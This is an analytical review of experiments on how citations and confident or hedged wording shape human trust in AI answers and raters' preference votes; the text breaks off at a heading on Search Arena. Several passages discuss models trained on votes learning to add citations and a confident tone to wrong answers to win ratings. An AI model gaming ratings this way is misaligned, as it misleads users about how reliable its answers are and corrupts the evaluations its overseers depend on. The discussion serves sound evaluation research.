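Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, draw on two theories to explain why people might trust an answer more when it has citations. One, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's work, treats trust as "anti-monitoring". For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch him repair the car. Citations let readers monitor an AI system, and having that option may reassure them even if they never use it. Participants in their study checked fewer than one in ten of the answers that had citations.

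Ding and colleagues take their other theory, social proof, from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People are more willing to do something when they see others doing it, and the researchers suggest that a citation similarly looks like an endorsement.

The theories lead to different predictions. If citations work as endorsements, five should reassure readers more than one, and a respected journal more than an unknown blog. If citations work by giving readers the opportunity to check, one usable link may be enough, and a citation number that doesn't lead to a source should have little effect once readers know this. On the anti-monitoring account, readers who open sources should tend to trust the answer less. That correlation would not show whether their doubt led to the checking or resulted from it.

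Citations give readers a reason to trust an answer, because a writer who invites them to check her sources has probably taken care to get them right, provided that she would suffer if caught in a mistake. Social proof is a weaker analogy for citations, because whoever wrote a cited page has usually never seen the answer and so cannot have endorsed it.

### When relying on a cue is a mistake

Whether citations are good evidence of accuracy depends on how often correct and wrong answers have them. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is correct once a reader has seen that it has a citation:

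$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{cited})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cited})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{cited}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{cited}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones have citations, a citation doubles the odds that an answer is correct. A rater who first gave the answer a 50% chance of being correct should raise that to 67% after seeing a citation. The table compares this with other invented rates.

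| Correct answers with citations | Wrong answers with citations | Effect of a citation on the odds | Chance correct, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | × 2 | 67% |
| 95% | 90% | × 1.06 | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | × 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | × 0.75 | 43% |

If a system cites sources in every answer, raters can't use its citations to tell which answers are correct. In the last row, answers with citations are less likely to be correct, as might happen if a system added more citations when it had less to say.

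The effect is larger in a preference comparison, because the rater also notices when the other answer has no citations. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is correct, each is equally likely to be the correct one, and the writers cite independently at the 80% and 40% rates. If only answer A has citations, the odds that A is the correct one are

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.2} = 6$$

or 86%. Now suppose that A comes from a system that always cites sources and B from a forum where nobody does. Every pair looks the same whichever answer is correct, so the chance is still 50%. A rater who applies what she learned from human writers would be 86% sure with no good reason.

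Relying on tone and citations can be reasonable when the author is human. A person usually has to find a source before citing it, which is easier when the claim is true, and she risks her reputation by sounding certain. A language model can add a bracketed number or omit "I think" almost as easily when the claim is wrong as when it is right. Its citations could still be informative if it cited only after finding a passage that supported the claim. But training on raters' votes may teach a model to add citations and a confident tone to wrong answers too, and Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that such training disproportionately increases the assertiveness of a model's answers.

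Human confidence can become a less reliable sign of accuracy in a similar way. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a hesitant eyewitness might express more confidence after an investigating officer tells her she identified the right suspect. By the trial, the jury would see an honest witness who was certain but wrong.

A cue can also help a rater and still distort the win rate. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time and the forum 50%, independently of each other, and only the system's answers have citations. In pairs where only one answer is correct, it is the system's 70% of the time. A rater who can't judge the content therefore does best by always choosing the answer with citations. But her votes give the system a 100% win rate in those pairs, when its accuracy justifies only 70%.

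### When people learn about errors

Confidence can also count against a source. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurts a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a courtroom transcript. They considered a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than an uncertain one, unless the transcript showed that the witness had made a mistake about when a thief left a room, in which case they considered the uncertain witness more credible. The second had 103 participants and two witnesses to a car accident. Participants at first believed the confident witness, but trusted the uncertain one more after learning that both had been wrong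 about something else that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)* that people treat confidence as a valid cue until they have evidence of a person's calibration. An AI system that is often confidently wrong should therefore lose votes if raters find out.

People may keep trusting someone after learning that they were overconfident, depending on how they expressed it. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) compared verbal and nonverbal expressions of confidence in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* Nathan Meikle says in Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2018) that candidates who expressed overconfidence nonverbally remained the most trusted even after it was revealed. Readers might also forgive an AI answer that sounds confident only because it lacks hedges, but this is a guess by analogy.

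Sah and colleagues tested how much the influence of an adviser's confidence depends on people learning whether the adviser was right. Their 377 participants, mostly students, estimated people's weights from photographs, received advice and could then revise their estimates. The fictional advisers were either very confident (95% on average) or unconfident (30%), and either always right or always wrong. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never did, and some could find out by giving up a prize-draw ticket. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

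| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

In the group with free feedback, participants moved further towards accurate advice than inaccurate advice (0.82 against 0.53), and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. In the other two groups, confidence made a significant difference and accuracy did not.

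Advisers' confidence also discouraged participants from checking their advice. Participants had five chances to buy feedback, and on average bought it 1.58 times when the adviser was unconfident and 0.63 times when he was confident. Those who had to pay for feedback rated accurate advisers as more credible, but followed confident advisers' advice more closely.

A rater who would lose time by opening a source is in much the same position as the participants who had to pay. She may also have less attention for judging calibration. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults relied less on calibration when they did a second task at the same time. As *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* explains, two witnesses had each been right once and wrong once, but only one had been unsure when she was wrong. Adults without the second task later believed her, while those with it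 believed the witness who had been confident both times, as five- and six-year-olds did. Comparing two long answers against a list of instructions may be similarly demanding.

People giving one-off ratings rarely get the feedback that would lead them to trust an overconfident source less. The rater votes and moves on to another question, usually without learning which answer was right. Blinding makes this worse, because she can't connect a confident mistake with the system that made it when that system's answers appear again. Practice won't necessarily help either. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that people seldom get prompt, clear feedback in everyday life, and that police officers grow more confident about detecting lies as they gain experience, though experience doesn't necessarily bring expertise.

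A rater can still get some feedback from the answer itself. If she spots a confident mistake in the first paragraph, she may doubt the rest, as the students doubted a witness who was wrong about the time. A definite tone could then win votes from raters who don't know the subject but lose votes from those who do.

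## Experiments on confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes from raters. They had language models write in different tones, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those the researchers found themselves.

### Cautious and assertive texts

The texts were again summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by five models. For some texts, the researchers told the model to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers who could not see the instructions provided 7,200 annotations of the 1,500 texts. As before, separate groups rated overall quality and marked errors, and a third group rated assertiveness and complexity. Because an instruction might change how many mistakes a model made, the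 researchers labelled 300 of the texts themselves and used these labels as their standard.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error rate, crowdworkers | Factual error rate, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in assertive texts and the most in cautious ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. They marked less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in assertive texts, about a fifth as many in texts written without an instruction, and more than half as many in cautious ones. They missed these errors even though the researchers had asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Complex language had no such effect. Crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer.

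The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so crowdworkers were not judging the same text in different tones. With the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the error rates above, but the remaining cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, for example, one model wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers first generated a neutral answer, then had a model add hedges or definitive phrases without changing the content or the level of detail.

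The researchers' own labels are also a weak standard, because the researchers knew what they expected to find and could see how assertive each text was. If they divided the 300 texts evenly among the five settings, the three error rates represent only about 6, 12 and 14 faulty texts, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive texts even though there was no sign that those texts contained fewer.

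Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertive texts seem better or better texts seem more assertive. The question's wording probably raised the figure too, since crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and persuasiveness overlaps with quality. The hidden instructions provide a better test. The assertive instruction raised quality ratings only slightly, while the cautious one produced the lowest ratings.

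This experiment included no human-written reference texts, because none existed in several tones. In a separate comparison of the references with four models, Hosking and colleagues report that the references received the lowest quality scores, but this is true only of crowdworkers who had also checked the texts for errors. They gave the references 3.50 and the next-lowest source 3.51. Crowdworkers who rated only quality ranked the references third of five. The comparison shows that a human-written reference isn't automatically better than a model's text, but not that tone caused the references' low scores.

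The evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive comes mainly from Llama 2. Meta trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model so that its answers score highly with a reward model. At the same quality rating, Llama 2's texts were more assertive than those of Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores by another method. The researchers call the finding preliminary, which is fair because the two models differ in many other ways and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

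### A penalty for hedging

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, sounding cautious lowered ratings more than sounding assertive raised them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a related pattern in four datasets that developers used to train a reward model, including the WebGPT comparisons. They counted hedges and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain", in the preferred and rejected texts.

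Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the winning texts and 5.02% of the losing ones. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the winning texts and 2.95% of the losing ones, the opposite of what we would expect if raters liked confidence. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts, which had neither kind of phrase, 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

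These differences are small. Plain texts would win about 52% of comparisons with hedged ones if the 9% is a ratio, or about 55% if it is a gap in percentage points. These correspond to log-odds shifts of 0.09 and 0.18, both less than half the smaller shift in the invented examples above.

The reward model's scores differed far more. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities with replies such as "I think it's", and averaged its scores for each kind of wording. They also showed 25 people the openings of replies from an AI agent called Marvin and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

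| Wording | Average reward-model score | People who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | Nearly 90% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | Nearly 90% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | About 10% |

Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater would prefer one text to the other. Interpreted this way, the model's scores imply that raters would prefer a plain reply to a hedged one more than 99% of the time, although raters had shown only a mild preference. The test replies contained little besides the phrase itself, so the gap would probably be smaller between full answers. The result also comes from only one open model and one kind of question.

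People relied on plain replies about as often as on emphatic ones, which helps explain why emphasis earned no reward. Readers already take "The capital is Nouakchott" as a confident statement, so "I'm 100% certain" adds little. This narrows the claim that raters like confidence to the claim that they dislike hedging. If they only dislike hedging, a developer would not gain votes by adding "definitely" to plain answers, but the system would have an advantage in win rate when the reference answers hedge and its own do not, as in the bread example, where the forum reply began "Pretty sure". ChatGPT had this kind of advantage on Stack Overflow, where it hedged less than people did.

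However, Zhou and colleagues go further than their data allow when they call the pattern a bias against uncertainty. The winning and losing texts differed in content as well as wording. When the researchers gave nine models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the answers with hedges were correct, compared with 53% of those with emphatic phrases. Raters may have rejected some hedged texts because the texts contained mistakes, or because they reasonably took a hedge as a sign of one.

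Zhou and colleagues also compared versions from the same model families, which gives better evidence about the effect of training than the Llama 2 comparison does. In the GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges. This could happen even if raters don't reward emphasis. If they penalise hedges more than emphatic phrases, training on their choices could remove hedges faster.

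### Deliberately flawed answers

A preference for confident-sounding answers would matter less if raters reliably caught serious mistakes. Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether they do in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, then edited the answers to ensure they had the intended flaws. One answer with major errors recommended relieving stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

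The researchers compared 12 kinds of answer in every pairing and in both orders, for 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 crowdworkers, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged 200 of the comparisons as experts. The researchers used the votes to calculate Elo ratings, which come from chess and follow the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of about 64%.

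| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Correct with grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

By these ratings, crowdworkers would prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one about 58% of the time, and experts about 31% of the time. When both answers are the same length, crowdworkers would prefer a correct answer to one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts. The experts' ratings are less precise because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

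Wu and Aji then asked for separate votes on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This barely helped the crowdworkers, who still rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963). Many of them evidently did not check the facts even when asked specifically about accuracy.

The experiment varied errors, length and grammar, but not confidence, so it can't show that raters missed the mistakes because of tone. Longer answers also contain more detail, which readers may reasonably value. But crowdworkers rated a correct answer only slightly above a badly wrong one, so even a modest effect of tone could change which one they prefer.

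### Hedges and reliance

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) changed how AI answers began but kept their content the same. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most could see answers from a fictional AI search engine that got four of them right. In one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" instead of "Yes" or "No". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but". Participants could use any other source they liked.

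| Group | Final answer agreed with the AI | Final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, and the differences between groups were not significant, although participants who saw them agreed with hedged answers less often than with unhedged ones (70.9% against 84.7%). In the first-person group, participants searched the internet for 34% of the questions with hedged answers and 23% of the others, so the hedges seem to have prompted some of them to check.

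The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Accuracy rose anyway because the AI was right only half the time, and people without it did better than people who relied on it. With an AI that is usually right, random hedges could lower accuracy instead.

In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, participants found out after each round whether they had been right to rely on Marvin, so they could learn how much its wording meant. When Marvin used emphatic phrases for correct answers and hedges for wrong ones, they made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and participants made the right choice only 86% of the time in later rounds, even though its wording was accurate again. When the five misleading answers were instead correct but hedged, participants recovered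 to 98%. The results suggest that confident mistakes harm people's later decisions about when to rely on Marvin more than unnecessary hedging does, though each version had only 25 participants and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth as likely spammers.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was correct. It did not measure whether they acted on the answer. In the main experiment on wording, with 179 people, the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none.

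Participants thought answers were more likely to be correct when the model expressed more certainty. This is consistent with the finding that emphasis brings no benefit, because "somewhat sure" is a hedge and this experiment had no plainly worded version. The cautious explanations sometimes also gave reasons for doubt, so only the versions without an explanation differed in the certainty phrase alone.

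Longer explanations also raised participants' estimates but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Participants averaged 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference the researchers treat as no real change.

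Steyvers and colleagues calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When they kept only the accuracy estimates that participants had made after reading a phrase that matched this confidence, the estimates followed the model's actual accuracy more closely.

### More recent experiments on tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) replaced individual words in an AI's explanations of its moral judgements to make them sound hedged, neutral or confident. Each of the 800 participants read one judgement and its explanation, about a situation shown in a picture and a short text. The researchers had planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in most of the explanations. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to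 make similar judgements.

A confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with the neutral one. If two thirds of readers would report an error with the neutral tone, about 55% would do so with the confident one. The estimate combines faulty and sound explanations, so people may have become less willing to report any error rather than worse at finding real ones. Tone did not significantly affect agreement with the verdict or trust. These two measures were strongly correlated (0.82), so participants may have judged the system mainly by whether it reached the conclusion they favoured. The neutral versions used mild hedges such as "likely", so the experiment does not show whether emphatic wording has more effect than a plain statement.

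In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged a worker's replies to instructions about placing puzzle pieces. The worker had placed only 36% of the pieces correctly. Participants rated generic replies 77.6 out of 100 for correctness, replies with more description 67.3, and hedged replies 56.1. With hedged replies, participants rated correct placements an average of 27.7 points higher than wrong ones, compared with 16.8 points for descriptive replies and no difference for generic ones. In an exploratory "self-hedged" condition, replies sounded about as unsure as the hedged ones, but the gap was only 8.8 points, suggesting that sounding doubtful was not enough to help people judge correctness.

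Confidence displays seem to have weaker effects. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) mostly tested indicators such as percentages and labels alongside a chatbot's answers. People rated answers marked high-confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62, or about a sixth of a standard deviation). Once they learned which answers were correct, their trust fell further after high-confidence answers.

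### Preference, perceived accuracy and reliance

These experiments measured several outcomes, and a change in one doesn't always bring a change in another.

| Study | What differed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, datasets | Wording and content of existing texts | Preference |
| Wu and Aji | Errors, length and grammar | Preference |
| Hosking and colleagues | Tone, along with content and length | Quality rating, perceived errors |
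| Steyvers and colleagues | Stated certainty and length | Perceived accuracy |
| *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* | Hedges and description | Perceived accuracy |
| *When Should I Trust This?* | Confidence indicators | Perceived accuracy, trust |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening phrase | Reliance, trust, accuracy of final answers |
| Zhou and colleagues, trivia | Opening phrase | Reliance |
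| Park and colleagues | Individual words | Error reports, agreement, trust |
| *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* | Tone and detail, separately | Change in belief |

Neither the two analyses of preference votes nor the experiments that changed only a phrase directly measure how many votes a system would gain by removing its hedges. The analyses compared texts with different content, and participants in the experiments were asked about one answer at a time.

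People's reliance on an AI's answers may not predict those votes. Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use the AI again after seeing first-person hedges (2.91 on a 5-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), although the hedges had made their own answers more accurate. Votes based on that willingness would have favored the version without hedges.

A hedge could also matter more or less in a side-by-side comparison than it did for these participants. If the two answers make different claims and only one is hedged, a rater who can't check either may choose the firm one because of the hedge. If both make the same claim, she may take their agreement as a sign that the hedged answer is right too. But the answers are then equally accurate, so she may vote on tone alone.

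## Experiments on citations

Citations are easier than tone to study on their own because a researcher can add a bracketed number to an answer without changing its wording. When Ding and colleagues added citations to a chatbot's answers, people trusted the answers slightly more.

### The presence of citations

Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers' website cut to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations on every answer. The citations appeared as numbers, such as [1], and participants could hover over a number to see the source's web address. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

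| Citations | Average trust | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

The website searched for sources only after GPT-4 had finished its answer, so the citations can't have made the answers more accurate. The search made participants wait slightly longer for answers with citations, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this delay from the effect of the citations.

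Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, or a sixth of a standard deviation. This effect was highly significant in the researchers' tests, but their analysis code treats the 3,040 ratings as independent, even though each participant gave about ten. Someone who trusts chatbots will tend to give high ratings throughout, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten from different people. By a rough calculation, the effect would stop being significant if the correlation between one person's ratings exceeded about 0.44. The paper doesn't report this correlation.

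Li and Aral (2025) found a smaller effect in a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed 4,927 Americans the answers that Google's AI search had given to nine queries, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

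References raised the score by 0.09, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers reshuffled participants among the groups in a simulation to account for each person having given several ratings. A difference this large arose by chance in 3% of the reshuffles, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. References had more effect on people without a college degree and on those who did not work in technology.

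Li and Aral gave another group answers with coloured highlighting on statements that other web pages seemed to support or contradict. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16, more than references raised it. As with hedges, a visible sign of doubt had a larger effect than a sign of reliability.

Both experiments therefore support a small effect of the presence of citations on trust when the text of the answer stays the same.

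### One citation or five

Ding and colleagues expected five citations to inspire more trust than one, but the difference was only 0.07 points. They suggest that one well-chosen citation may be enough. The small difference fits the anti-monitoring account of citations better than the social proof account.

However, the experiment can't rule out a modest advantage for five citations. The margin of error on the difference is at least ±0.2 points, and larger once we allow for repeated ratings from the same people. The five citations also appeared together, as [1,2,3,4,5], so participants could not identify the sources without using the mouse. An answer with a separate citation after each of five claims might look better researched.

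Participants also could not compare the two versions, because each person saw the same number of citations on every answer. Someone who sees only [1] on each of ten answers has no reason to think one citation is too few, whereas a rater comparing two answers side by side might.

### Random, broken and irrelevant citations

Of the people who saw citations in the same experiment, 110 saw "valid" ones and 87 saw random ones. For a valid citation, the website searched Google for the text of the answer and cited the top results. For a random citation, it reused a web address it had found for an earlier participant's question.

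In a regression that adjusted for demographics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. These figures suggest that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations, but the researchers don't report a test of this difference over all the answers. Its standard error would be roughly 0.11 even if every rating were independent, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

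They directly compared random citations with none only for answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The two groups are also hard to compare, since people who check a citation may have already doubted the answer. The abstract of the published version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), states that citations significantly increased trust even when they were random, but the reported tests do not establish this.

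The lower trust in random citations is also uncertain. Valid and random citations looked identical until participants hovered over them, which they did for only about one answer in ten. If unchecked answers earned the same trust in both groups, a gap of 0.27 over all answers would require a gap of about 2.7 among the checked ones. Checked answers with valid citations would then have averaged above the scale's maximum of 10. Some of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as chance differences between the two groups of people. By the same rough calculation as before, a correlation of only about 0.16 between one person's ratings would be enough to make the gap statistically insignificant.

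The researchers found no sign in later ratings that participants who had seen a random citation trusted the chatbot less from then on.

Li and Aral tested a milder fault, a single bad reference among good ones. They prepared a second version with this fault for seven of their nine answers. The bad reference was a broken link in five answers and a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the reference group saw the faulty version of three of these answers, chosen at random, and the sound version of the other four.

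One bad reference lowered trust by 0.02, which was not significant. The estimate for broken links is precise enough to suggest that one broken link probably does not cancel the benefit of having references. The estimate for irrelevant links is much less precise, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. That is more than the entire benefit of references, so the experiment could not have shown whether an irrelevant link removed that benefit. It also did not test an answer whose references were all bad.

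The other two answers were already faulty when the researchers collected them. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's system included measures against deflation, such as raising government spending. Careful readers could have spotted the mistake from the title of the article it cited, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Yet this was one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust.

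A citation can also be "valid" in several senses. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Ding and colleagues' valid citations linked to real pages on the right subject, but the researchers did not report checking that those pages supported the answers. Their experiment therefore compared related pages with mostly unrelated ones. A page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim would probably be harder to notice than a broken or random link.

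The evidence that valid citations increase trust is therefore weaker than the evidence that having citations does. People may trust an answer less when its citations are random, and they seem to overlook a single broken link, but neither experiment shows that people trust an answer with entirely irrelevant citations more than one with no citations.

### Why checking goes with lower trust

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked citations on 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check, even if the participant didn't open the page. Of the participants shown five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one. Some checks may have been accidental, particularly with five citations, because five numbers in a row take up more of the screen.

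Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. This doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because participants chose which citations to check. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or a contested subject may have led to both the doubt and the checking.

Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that doubt came before checking, so their regression uses trust to predict checking. Researchers could test this by displaying the address automatically on a random half of the answers and comparing the ratings.

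### Sources that helped people reject wrong answers

Citations can also expose mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people and a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers were either a single sentence or a paragraph with an explanation, and half of each kind came with three clickable sources. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the internet themselves.

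The table shows how often their final answer agreed with Theta's.

| Theta's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one sentence | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Correct, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, one sentence | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both. Even with sources, more than two thirds of participants accepted the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

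Participants opened at least one source about 26% of the time when sources were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 20% for those who had none. Since participants chose whether to click, some of this gap may come from differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't. But 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

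This result depends on how Kim and colleagues obtained the sources. They took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A wrong answer therefore often came with pages that contradicted it. A system that bases its answers on the sources it finds may instead repeat a mistake from one of them, and a rater who opens that source would see the mistake confirmed. Kim and colleagues expect that broken or useless links would not help, and they warn that such links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

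Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each response offered "good justification for its answer". Giving these ratings is closer to what raters do in an evaluation than deciding whether to accept an answer is.

| Theta's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one sentence | 2.58 | 4.45 |
| Correct, with explanation | 5.52 | 5.99 |
| Wrong, one sentence | 2.81 | 3.90 |
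| Wrong, with explanation | 5.51 | 5.44 |

Adding sources to wrong one-sentence answers raised their ratings by more than a point, even though it made people less likely to accept them. A source is a kind of justification, so the higher rating is partly deserved, but a rater could give it without noticing that the source contradicts the answer. With explanations, which are closer to what AI systems usually write, sources raised the ratings only of correct answers. Participants rated correct and wrong explanations almost identically without sources, but rated the correct ones about half a point higher with sources.

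When Theta's answer was wrong, people who opened a source rated its justification 0.79 points lower than people who did not, but when the answer was correct, the gap was only 0.25 points. If doubts people had before opening a source fully explained these gaps, the gaps should be more similar, unless people already doubted the wrong answers more. What people found in the sources probably also affected their ratings.

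How often people open sources depends on the setting. In a preliminary study, 16 participants used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher, and they opened sources 64% of the time. Raters might therefore check sources more when an evaluator watches them or asks them to explain their choices than when they work alone.

### Where readers want citations

The value of a citation also depends on the claim. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. The sentences came from eight categories based on the labels Wikipedia's editors use to mark problems.

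People most often wanted citations for medical claims. They chose medical sentences over vague ones 76% of the time and over unclear ones 66% of the time. They chose sentences containing numbers 62% of the time. Each of the 2,596 pairs in the dataset had only one judge, and each combination of categories had only about 93 pairs, so the percentages for single combinations are uncertain by about ten points either way.

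These are preferences about where a citation belongs, and Ando and Harada did not test whether adding a citation there raises an answer's rating. If it does, a system that always cites would gain more from citations on medical questions than on other subjects, so its win rate would depend on the mix of questions.

### From ratings to votes

Participants in these experiments rated answers one at a time. To estimate roughly how their ratings might translate into votes, suppose that a rater gives two answers independent ratings that follow a bell curve, and votes for the one rated higher. The table gives the first version's win rate in each comparison under these assumptions.

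| Feature | Comparison | Difference in rating | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | One or five citations against none (Ding and colleagues) | 0.41 out of 10 | 55% |
| Presence | References against none (Li and Aral) | 0.09 out of 7 | 52% |
| Presence, correct answer with explanation | Three sources against none (Kim and colleagues) | 0.47 out of 7 | 59% |
| Presence, wrong answer with explanation | Three sources against none (Kim and colleagues) | −0.07 out of 7 | 49% |
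| Number | Five citations against one (Ding and colleagues) | 0.07 out of 10 | 51% |
| Validity | Valid citations against random ones (Ding and colleagues) | 0.27 out of 10 | 53% |
| Validity | Sound references against one bad link (Li and Aral) | 0.02 out of 7 | 50% |

Most of these shifts are smaller than the invented ones used earlier to illustrate style bias, but real votes could shift further. Much of the variation in the ratings comes from some people being more trusting than others, and this cancels out when one person compares two answers. A missing citation is also easier to notice beside an answer that has one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment saw answers with and without sources, and 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources.

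If both answers cite real sources and raters open them, however, the citations could make the win rate a better measure of accuracy.

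## What votes and ratings on cited answers show

In Search Arena's thousands of votes between pairs of AI answers that cite sources, the answer with more citations tended to win. But when researchers voted on scientific answers, those with more citations tended to win less often, with other features held equal. Nobody added or removed citations at random in either case, so both results are correlations. Citations themselves may win votes, or systems that find more sources may also write better answers.

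### Public votes in Search Arena

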